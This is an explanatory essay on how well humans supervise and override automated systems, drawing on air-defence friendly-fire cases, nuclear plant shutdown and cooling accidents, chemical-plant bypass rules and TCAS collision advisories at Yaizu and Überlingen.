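People can also trust an automated system too little. In what is called algorithm aversion, people who have seen a system make mistakes reject its advice even though it outperforms them. Training that only teaches suspicion could therefore lead people to catch more wrong decisions but also object to more correct ones.

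### Why better automation can leave a worse supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how improving a machine can make its operator less effective. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore has little to do in normal operation but must handle the hardest problems when something goes wrong.

Meanwhile the operator's skills fade. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long time monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. When they take over in an emergency, they cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve knowledge easily only when they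 use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 depended on the skills of former manual operators, whom nobody would be able to replace.

Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

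Engineers often install a computer because it can take in more information than a person, and faster. The operator then cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Much of this is inferred from how operators work, with only a few measurements to support it, and some of it depends on the plant. Operators get regular practice where alarms are frequent, but Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest spending on training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators need practice in solving unfamiliar problems as well as drills.

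### The time needed to take over

Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called by an alarm doesn't have that time, so their first actions rest on whatever the display shows at that moment. They can't base a decision on the wider state of the plant until they have had time to check and think.

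Regaining control takes longer than touching the controls. A driver may grip the wheel within a second or two and still not know why the car handed over control. A test that stops timing when the person first touches a control measures reaction time, but designers need to know how long the person takes to complete the right action.

A mean response time doesn't show how often operators override a wrong decision in time. Suppose an override works only if the operator finishes within eight seconds. In one control room, operators take between five and seven seconds. In another, half take two seconds and half take ten. The mean is six seconds in both, but everyone in the first room succeeds and half the operators in the second fail. The mean also leaves out operators who never respond, because they have no time to record. If researchers drop these cases, the published results make operators look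 more reliable than they were.

The useful measure of how well operators catch a wrong automated decision is the share who complete the right action before the deadline, counting those who never respond as failures. Designers can also measure the time by which 99% of operators have completed that action. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of operators meet a deadline takes about 300 consecutive trials without a failure.

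Bainbridge based the choice between manual and automatic shutdown on how quickly the process can fail. Manual shutdown is usable if the plant can be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. If the plant can fail within a few seconds without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these speeds, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it needs no thought.

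### Patriot and Aegis

The same override can be more useful in one organisation than in another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Both can operate in three ways: a person identifies each target manually, the computer picks out threats for a person to engage, or the system fires automatically unless a person stops it.

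Army guidance from 2002 made fully automatic mode the default for the Patriot missile system, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said that the training was rote and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them against coalition aircraft, which killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Those crews could have vetoed the attack, but the veto added little protection because the operator accepted the computer's classification.

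The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several sailors help identify a contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. This approach also failed in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

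The Patriot crews failed to correct the machine's error, while the Vincennes crew made an error that the machine had not. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither policy removes the risk. Their comparison cannot show which policy is safer, because it does not count correct engagements or mistakes that crews caught in time. The 1991 manual is also poor evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained, because it dates from after the incident.

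The share of wrong automated decisions that people catch and override depends on the particular crew and the orders they are under. This matters to designers because a different default mode or training syllabus can change that share even if the equipment stays the same.

### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

These findings fit a more general argument that human supervision fails mainly over a middle range of reliability. When a machine errs often, people see the errors and keep checking. When it is almost perfect, they stop checking, but this does little harm because there is hardly anything to catch. In the middle range, people check less even though the machine is still wrong often enough to hurt someone.

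On this argument, nobody should count on a person who only monitors such a machine to make it safe. Engineers can wait until the machine is clearly better than a skilled human before they let it make high-stakes decisions. Or they can divide the task, giving the machine only the parts it performs almost perfectly and leaving parts that demand real work to people. A person who actively does part of the job stays practised and alert, and doesn't have to check the machine's part.

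Skitka's data give the argument some support. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of the wrong ones (correlation −0.44). But the aid's instructions were only 94% reliable, far below what an engineer would accept in a shutdown system, and students still followed most of the wrong ones. The dangerous range of reliability evidently starts quite low. Its upper limit is hard to locate because an average error rate doesn't show how a system performs in unforeseen situations.

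One way to keep supervisors alert is to insert deliberate errors and see whether they notice, but this makes a reliable machine appear less reliable. Bainbridge objected to artificially raising the computer's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it. In an emergency, that distrust could lead them to cancel a correct action.

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Santoro (2026) proposes that operators stop second-guessing single decisions and watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements. Monitoring tools would help them spot these signs, and they would step in when they did. Santoro gives the example of soldiers who have a report of a threat involving a white van and then see one. They must balance the risk of missing an attack against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro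 wants commanders and designers to set that balance in advance, because a frightened person with a few seconds to decide will set it inconsistently.

Critics reply that combat is too varied for rules made in advance. Santoro answers that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data is unlikely to be easier for one exhausted operator. This argument works best when the operator has no more information than the machine, as Santoro assumes, but an operator who can see children beside a van does have more.

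In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) also think a final human veto comes too late, because algorithms may have made important choices before anyone sees the proposed strike. The Patriot case offers some support for monitoring the whole system. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, operators had noticed errors in some of Patriot's displays but still acted on its threat classifications. If the crew had been under orders to treat a faulty display as a reason to leave automatic mode, they would have had grounds to do so before anyone fired.

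Santoro offers no measurements of how well people detect systemic failure, and there are reasons to doubt that they do it well. Bainbridge thought it humanly impossible to monitor for rare malfunctions without an alarm. Operators also need to see repeated mistakes to recognize a pattern. If a fault makes a machine wrong in one action out of ten, the first mistake will come, on average, at the tenth action and the second at the twentieth. A fleet of cars performs that many actions quickly, but an aircraft that has lost cabin pressure makes only one descent, which its pilots have to judge. Systemic monitoring therefore suits machines that act often. For other machines, it can catch a fault that appears before the emergency, such as a dead sensor, but it cannot replace a decision about the action in progress.

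### Testing an override before relying on it

A designer who wants to know whether an override will work has to test people and machine together. The Ohio State researchers, writing in AI Frontiers, recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the AI does well, struggles and fails, because an average can hide a rare disaster. They also warn against just patching each fault that a test reveals, because the next fault will be different. Operators must be able to recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. The researchers' method also needs a group that works without the machine. That comparison made it possible to trace the nurses' mistakes to the predictions.

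A realistic test also has to count the correct automated actions that people cancel, whereas the cockpit experiments mainly examined the wrong instructions that people followed. People tend to avoid relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which is known as algorithm aversion. Needless cancellations may therefore rise sharply after an operator sees the system fail, so the test should continue past the first failure.

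Surprise is harder to reproduce in an experiment. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail, and it did so on 12 events out of 100. An operator who has watched a system work for ten years has very different expectations. Researchers can surprise each participant perhaps once, so measuring a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes around 250 people. The failure should come after a long quiet period, to people with their normal workload, crew and standing orders, using equipment close to the real thing. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that uses a high-fidelity replica of a military targeting aid. In some trials the operator's display should show the same bad data that the machine used, and in others an independent instrument should contradict that data.

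When the machine is very reliable, even a good test with a few hundred trials can show only that an override increases harm, not that it reduces it. In one of the earlier examples, an override reduced harm only if the operator objected to fewer than about one in 125,000 right actions. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 375,000 right actions without a single needless objection.

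## Shutdown systems in nuclear and process plants

Nuclear engineers have long followed different rules for starting and stopping automated emergency actions. Operators may start a reactor shutdown whenever they think it necessary, but once it has begun it runs to completion, and only a separate, deliberate step afterwards returns the equipment to normal. The rules differ because cancelling a necessary shutdown does far more harm than starting an unnecessary one. They are harder to apply to emergency cooling, which operators eventually have to stop.

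### How a protection system decides

A reactor protection system measures quantities such as pressure, temperature and the number of neutrons in the core, which indicates how fast the chain reaction is running. Several separate channels, each with its own sensor, measure each quantity and compare it with a fixed limit. In a common arrangement, the reactor shuts down when any two of four channels read beyond the limit. Circuit breakers cut the power to the magnetic clamps that hold up the control rods, and the rods drop into the core. A power supply failure also releases the rods, so it cannot prevent a shutdown.

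The number of channels that must agree determines the balance between missed and spurious actions. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of failing to respond to a real danger and a 1% chance of giving a false signal on a normal occasion, and that the channels fail independently:

| Channels needed for shutdown | Chance of a missed action | Chance of a spurious action |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 1% | 1% |
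| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Adding a second channel reduces either missed shutdowns or unnecessary ones but increases the other, while a two-of-four system makes both rare. Technicians can also take one channel out of service for testing while the reactor runs, because any two of the other three can still shut it down.

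These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's failures to respond came from something that disabled all four at once, such as a shared calibration mistake, the two-of-four system would miss about 0.1% of dangers, 250 times as many as before. Adding a fifth or sixth channel would barely help.

*Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) is a staff paper on this weakness, sent to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It put the average demand on a reactor's protection system at ten times a year. A system that failed on one demand in 10,000 would then fail about once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, or about once a decade in a country with 100 reactors.

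### Starting and stopping a protective action

The rule on starting and stopping protective actions comes from Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standards. IEEE 279, as quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a protective function as covering "the initiation and completion of the protective action". Its successor, IEEE 603, requires deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. US regulations make the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 binding, according to the NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety*.

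A protective action must finish once it starts, so it does not end halfway if a sensor reading briefly returns to normal, and releasing a button is not enough to cancel it. The same requirement applies to an action that a person starts. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* calls for a manual start that depends on as little equipment as possible and, once begun, goes to completion.

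A control rod stops at the bottom of the core, but a cooling pump has no natural stopping point, and running it for too long can cause other problems. During the vote on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, some engineers asked whether the requirement for deliberate operator action ruled out terminating a protective action automatically. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) describes how the committee reworded the standard to clarify what it allowed.

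Operators also need to know why the system acted before they return it to normal. *Resetting Protective Devices*, guidance for nuclear facilities, advises them to understand and correct the cause before resetting a device. That is practical after a shutdown, when the reactor can stay off for days, but much harder with emergency cooling, because operators may have to decide whether to reduce the flow while still working out what has happened.

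### Salem, 1983

The case for letting people start a shutdown rests partly on two events at the Salem plant in New Jersey. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, on 22 and 25 February 1983 the automatic signal to shut down Unit 1 reached both of its trip breakers but neither opened, although opening either one would have shut down the reactor. Operators shut it down by hand both times. Minogue reports that on 25 February they did so after 30 seconds, and that the event caused no core damage or release of radioactivity.

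The NRC traced the failure to badly maintained relays, which open the breakers when the automatic signal arrives. The relays in both breakers had worn excessively. No matter how many sensors detected the danger, their signal had to act through one of these two breakers, and both had the same fault.

The manual switch at Salem worked because it also operated a second device in each breaker, called a shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not reach. A switch that sent its signal only through the same worn relays would have failed too. The NRC later required plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well.

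Salem is weaker evidence for relying on people as the regular backup. Thirty seconds was quick enough that day, but a faster accident might have allowed less time. Minogue's paper recommended more automation. One proposal required a second, differently designed way to interrupt power to the control rods. Another required new boiling-water reactors to start a backup shutdown system automatically; in the existing design, the operator had to start it.

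The nuclear industry doubted that it needed new rules. Electricity companies submitted 31 of the 39 public comments on earlier proposals, and the most frequent comment was that no rule was necessary. Supporters of the existing regulations could point out that protection systems already had redundant parts and that the NRC could deal with unreliable plants individually. NRC staff replied that redundancy does little against a fault shared by the redundant parts. They estimated that the changes would cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant and judged that the reduction in risk justified the cost.

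The second failure came three days after the first, so the plant had returned to operation with the fault still present. A successful manual shutdown can hide a failed automatic one unless somebody checks which of them opened the breakers. The NRC later required plants, among other measures, to describe how they would analyse each unscheduled shutdown before restarting.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

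At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the automatic shutdown worked, but operators then cut back the automatic cooling. Early on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the control rods dropped eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The chain reaction ended, but the core still needed cooling water because decaying radioactive material continued to produce heat, initially about 6% of the earlier output.

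The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. It stuck open, and water and steam escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that power to the valve had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and delivered roughly 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

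The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely with water, because the pressure would then be hard to control and the equipment might be damaged. Edward Frederick, the operator who reduced the flow, later said the rising level had made him think the emergency pumps were supplying too much water.

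The pressuriser gauge was probably accurate, but the level in the pressuriser did not show how much water was in the reactor. Five and a half minutes into the accident, steam began to form in the reactor and pushed water into the pressuriser, which looked fuller while the reactor was losing water. The operators responded by draining off more water.

Other instruments pointed to the leak. The pressure was falling while the water temperature stayed constant, which should have warned the crew that the reactor was losing coolant. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, and one procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the valve was open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled readings of about 230°F, but the pipe often ran hot because of a small leak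 that predated the accident, and he attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. Over 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the computer that printed them fell more than two hours behind.

Operators finally closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. but did not restore a strong flow of emergency water for almost another hour. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core's height may have been above the water.

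Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators erred only after the plant had entered conditions that engineers did not then understand. Much of this defence is well supported. The training simulator could not reproduce the accident. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps when the pressuriser level rose. That plant was running at only 9% power, and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do in such a case.

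The defence makes it harder to blame the crew but also weakens the case for letting operators stop emergency cooling on their own judgement. If the mistake came from standard training, another crew would probably have made it too. Two operators taught the same wrong lesson can agree and both be wrong, much as Salem's two breakers had the same worn part.

The start-but-not-stop rule gave little protection here. The pumps had already started, and the crew reduced the flow in a deliberate later step, as the rule requires. Making that step more awkward would not have helped, because the crew was convinced it was right. A better safeguard would specify the readings needed before anyone reduces the flow. Pressure and temperature together show how close the water is to boiling, which the pressuriser level alone does not.

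### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in Japan provides a stronger argument for leaving operators free to stop a cooling system, although the reactor suffered a meltdown. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake triggered the reactor's automatic shutdown, and its isolation condenser then started automatically. This device passes steam from the reactor through a tank of cool water, where the steam condenses and flows back by gravity.

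A timeline from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, records that operators stopped the condenser at 15:03, 17 minutes after the earthquake, by closing valves on its return pipes. They were following a cooling limit of 55°C an hour, which protects thick steel from the stresses of rapid cooling. The reactor's pressure had fallen to about 4 megapascals, and they wanted to keep it between 6 and 7. For boiling water, a fall from 7 megapascals to 4 corresponds to cooling from about 286°C to 250°C. The condenser had been running for only about ten minutes, so the reactor was cooling at more than three times the permitted rate.

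*Workers suspended cooling device at Fukushima plant*, a news report from November 2011, describes why workers stopped a condenser that cooled the reactor. According to the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), they feared that continued operation could damage the equipment and release radioactive material. The tsunami arrived 34 minutes after they first stopped the condenser. By then they were switching part of it on and off to control the pressure, and it was not cooling the reactor when the plant lost power.

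From later calculations, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency judged that using the condenser soon after the earthquake could have avoided a meltdown, but that in another case a meltdown would have been difficult to avoid even with the condenser running. A separate analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which TEPCO (2011) mentioned in a reply to a newspaper report, found that starting the condenser within an hour of the tsunami would have prevented the meltdown.

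These calculations show how much the condenser mattered, but they cannot establish whether the operators were wrong to stop it at 15:03. The crew might not have been able to restart it without power and working instruments. The key issues that Science Council of Japan (2017) still listed for Unit 1 included whether the condenser had been operated properly and whether the earthquake itself had broken a cooling pipe.

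Stopping the condenser was reasonable on the evidence available at 15:03. The reactor was off, the water level was normal, and the operators could reopen the valves within moments. The Three Mile Island crew, by contrast, had readings that contradicted their diagnosis. The limit the Fukushima crew followed did not account for the possibility that a power failure would make stopping the condenser irreversible. A rule for stopping emergency cooling could require operators to check whether they could still restart it after a power failure, and to leave it running if they could not.

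In both accidents, operators interrupted cooling partly to protect equipment. Engineers also have to weigh cooling against equipment protection when they fit emergency pumps with devices that stop the pumps before they are damaged. The NRC noted that keeping all these devices active protects the equipment, but also stops it when it is not in danger and may complicate the operators' recovery from an accident. Damaging a pump is justified if it saves the core, unless the plant will need that pump again soon afterward.

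### The first 30 minutes

Safety engineers try to design plants that don't depend on a quick and correct human response. When they analyse reactor accidents, they commonly assume that operators do nothing useful for an initial period, often 30 minutes. Any action needed sooner must be automatic, or the design must make it unnecessary.

The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8 formalises this approach. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, describes it as a way to decide whether operators may perform a safety action or whether the action needs automation or a redesign. To avoid overburdening operators, the standard sets minimum times that the plant must allow before engineers can count on a human action. These times are not targets for how quickly people should work, and the standard does not use them to set staffing or training.

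The delay gives people time to notice the event, find its cause, choose a procedure and carry it out. At Three Mile Island, the crew responded to the first alarms within seconds, but more than two hours passed before anyone closed the valve that stopped the leak. If a plant would suffer damage within ten minutes unless someone acted, its designers could not rely on a crew that might need 30 minutes to diagnose the problem. Automating such responses costs money, and the NRC estimated $53.7 million in equipment and installation for one programme on safety-related operator actions.

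Operators may still act during the initial period, and US rules even let them depart from the reactor's licence in an emergency. Assuming that they do nothing is therefore less cautious than it sounds, since it also assumes that they leave the emergency pumps running. At Three Mile Island, the harmful intervention came less than five minutes into the accident, well within any 30-minute period, and a calculation that left out human action would have predicted an undamaged core. A fuller safety analysis must also cover what happens if the crew misunderstands the event and switches off working equipment.

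### Bypasses in chemical plants

Chemical plants use similar automatic protection. For example, when a sensor detects that the pressure in a vessel is too high, a controller closes the feed valves before the vessel can burst. IEC 61511 is the international standard for these systems in the process industries. Operators can usually start a shutdown too. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* gives the example of a worker who sees a leak at a pipe joint while the pressure is still below the automatic limit and presses the shutdown button. If the plant's safety case relies on that response, then the button, its wiring, the procedure and the worker's training are all part of the safety function and need validation. The plant must also document which indication should prompt the worker, how much time the worker has to respond and how likely the response is to succeed.

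People more often prevent an automatic action by disabling it in advance. Technicians bypass a protective function so that they can test a sensor or repair a valve without shutting down the plant. A bypass works like an override granted before anyone knows whether an emergency will occur, and it can remain in force after everyone involved has left.

IEC 61511 sets conditions for bypassing a protection. Someone with the proper authority must approve the bypass, and keys or passwords should prevent others from applying it. The plant must limit how long the bypass may last. Production may continue during that time only if other measures reduce the risk adequately, such as a worker who watches a separate pressure gauge and can close the valves by hand. The plant must also log the bypass so that the next shift knows which protection is missing.

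A small calculation shows why the time limit matters. Suppose a dangerous rise in pressure occurs once in ten years on average, and the automatic function fails to stop one such rise in 100. The plant can then expect an accident once in 1,000 years:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

Now suppose technicians bypass the function for a total of 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, without any compensating measure. During those hours every dangerous rise leads to an accident, so the yearly rate becomes:

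0.1 × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.00199

The bypass almost doubles the risk, although the protection still works 99% of the time. If a worker stands by during the bypass and fails to respond only one time in ten, the rate falls to 0.00109, 9% above the original. The rate falls this far only if the worker has a gauge that still works and enough time to use it.

The same time in bypass multiplies the risk more when the protective function is more reliable. If the automatic function failed only once in 1,000 demands, the same 88 hours without a compensating measure would multiply the risk by about 11. The bypass would add almost the same number of accidents as before, but the original risk would be much smaller. The risk also increases if the maintenance itself disturbs the process. If dangerous increases in pressure were five times as frequent during the bypass, the plant in the first example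 would have six times its original risk.

The log guards against forgotten bypasses. In the first example, an eight-hour bypass once a year adds about 9% to the risk, while one left in place for a month multiplies it by nine. Three Mile Island may have had a similar lapse. Two days before the accident, workers closed two valves on the emergency supply to the steam generators for a test. The valves were shut when the accident began, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them in between. A maintenance tag hid one of the two lights that showed their position. An operator found the valves shut after eight minutes and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it distracted the crew from the leak.

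### Reactors designed to need no operator

Some new reactor designs would stay safe without any human response, for example by relying on natural circulation to remove heat. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports that new US licensing rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. The rules create a category of plants called self-reliant-mitigation facilities.

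The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria that a plant must meet. The plant must satisfy the safety limits without relying on human action, and the risk assessment must give the same result. The division of tasks between people and machines must not assign any required safety function to a person. The plant's response must rely on features that credible human errors, including failures to act, cannot disable. Finally, the plant must not need important human actions as an additional layer of defence.

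The requirement about human error covers mistaken actions, which the assumption that operators do nothing leaves out. A reactor that survives 30 minutes without help, but not a mistaken decision to switch off its pumps, would not qualify. Designers can comply by relying on physical properties that nobody can switch off or by adding hard protection against the error.

People have a reduced role at these plants. According to Perkins Coie, a law firm, "generally licensed reactor operators" replace operators with individual licences. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough of these generally licensed operators to monitor a fuelled reactor continuously. Operators at every Part 53 plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately from where they are, even if the plant's safety does not depend on their ability to do so.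 The section does not require a control that stops a shutdown.

The same section addresses two of the problems at Three Mile Island. Plants must show automatically which safety systems are in bypass. They must also indicate directly whether a relief valve is open or closed, so a light that shows only whether the valve has power would not be enough.

The NRC is also considering separate rules for very small reactors, which a company might build in a factory and deliver to a remote community or military base. The NRC set out the proposal, known as Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* on 1 May 2026. A presidential order of May 2025 had called for faster licensing of such reactors and set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. In October, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*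 described a different measure as the first major reactor rule completed under that order, which implies that Part 57 was still a proposal then.

To qualify under the proposal, a reactor could contain no more than ten tonnes of nuclear fuel material and would have to limit the radiation dose at the site boundary to 1 rem in an accident. That dose is about 1.6 times what the average person in the United States receives each year from all sources, including medical scans. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC also asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation.

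Remote operation would make it harder to provide simple manual control like that which worked at Salem. A shutdown command from another city depends on a communications link, which might fail in the same storm or cyberattack that endangers the reactor. Designers could make the reactor shut down whenever it loses the link, but this would cause more spurious shutdowns, which could be serious for a remote community with no other source of power in winter.

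## Aircraft collision advisories that pilots must follow

A pilot avoiding a collision has about half a minute to act and, unlike an operator shutting down a reactor, needs to know what another crew will do. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) therefore gives the two crews coordinated orders. In its basic form the system cannot move the controls, so each order works only if a pilot carries it out. International rules now require pilots to follow these orders even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

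### From radio signal to order

An airliner's transponder is a radio that answers an interrogation signal with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Ground radar stations and airborne TCAS units send these signals. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a TCAS unit can pick up replies from aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead, 20 to either side and 15 behind. It uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's bearing, range, altitude and closing speed, and then the time left until the two aircraft are closest. In the simplest case, this time is the range divided by the closing speed. Two jets crossing at right angles, each flying at 465 knots, close at about 660 knots, so they are about 6.4 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet.

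Above 20,000 feet, the unit gives a traffic alert when the aircraft are less than 48 seconds from their closest approach and the difference in altitude is too small. The crew should look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but should not manoeuvre yet, because the display is too imprecise to steer by and the other crew would not know about the manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The units usually order a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. They keep recalculating, and can strengthen an order to 2,500 feet a minute, weaken it or reverse it.

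SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025), from an aviation safety reference site, gives the response that the designers assumed: the pilot starts to manoeuvre after five seconds and changes vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A pilot who does this from level flight will have moved about 710 feet by the end of the 35 seconds. If both aircraft start at the same altitude, the gap between them as they pass depends on who obeys:

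| What the crews do | Vertical gap as they pass |
|---|---|
| Both obey | About 1,420 feet |
| One obeys and the other stays level | About 710 feet |
| One obeys and the other moves the opposite way at the same rate | None |
| Neither has TCAS, and one descends in the same way on a controller's instruction | About 710 feet |

Ignoring a TCAS advisory halves the separation the two aircraft would gain if both pilots complied, and maneuvering against it eliminates that separation. A pilot who descends when told to climb can cause a collision, even if the descent would have been safe without TCAS, because the other crew is following its own advisory to descend.

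### Japan, 2001

On 31 January 2001 a controller in Tokyo received an alert that two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging near the city of Yaizu. One was a Boeing 747 in a climbing turn with 427 people aboard, and the other was a DC-10 in level flight. By the FAA's account, the controller confused the flight numbers and told the 747 to descend. Immediately after the 747's crew began the descent, its TCAS issued an advisory to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction. The DC-10's crew was following a TCAS advisory to descend, so both aircraft were going down towards the same point.

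The crews could see each other. Just before their paths crossed, the 747's crew dived abruptly to pass underneath. Nobody died, but the manoeuvre seriously injured seven passengers and two cabin attendants. Japanese investigators drafted recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, stressing that crews should always comply with an advisory. They issued the recommendations in the summer of 2002, a few weeks after a collision over Germany killed 71 people.

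### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev TU154M of Bashkirian Airlines was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 freighter of the courier company DHL was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on courses at right angles, under the control of Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders, radio and radar:

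| Seconds before impact | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet quickly | | |
| 36 | | TCAS orders a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent; the captain starts it about two seconds later |
| 33 | | A copilot points out the climb order; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
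| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 20 | Reports the other aircraft on the right, though it is on the left | | |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's call | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb; the copilot mentions it again | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's pilot seems to have wavered. Six seconds after the climb order, he pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and two seconds after that the pilot pushed the column forward again. The copilot who had objected was sitting behind the commander and had no official role on the flight.

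If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had still flown the path it did, the Tupolev would have passed 1,110 feet below it, slightly more than the 1,000 feet the controller was trying to achieve. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory and died because the Tupolev's crew did not follow theirs.

The controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. He was working alone at two workstations and paying most attention to a delayed Airbus on another frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years. Technicians working on the radar system had disabled the controller's visual collision warning, and he did not know. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a warning on his screen about two minutes before the collision, but he could not reach Zurich because its telephone lines were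 out of service. Rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own airspace, so he did not warn the crews directly.

### Why the two crews disagreed

The FAA reports that both crews were following the procedures their airlines had taught them. The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller has priority. DHL's manual followed an American circular that clearly told crews to obey the advisory. The BFU therefore listed contradictory regulations and manuals as a systemic cause, along with the staffing in Zurich. It identified the two immediate causes as the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against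 the advisory.

Three of the countries involved asked the BFU to publish their disagreements, which appear in the appendices with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. That may explain why they ignored the second climb order, but the first came about 16 seconds before the controller mentioned the traffic, when the Tupolev had barely left 36,000 feet. Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew, on the same frequency, could have heard the Tupolev being told to descend and avoided it. They might have, but they would have had to work out within seconds that they should disobey their own advisory.

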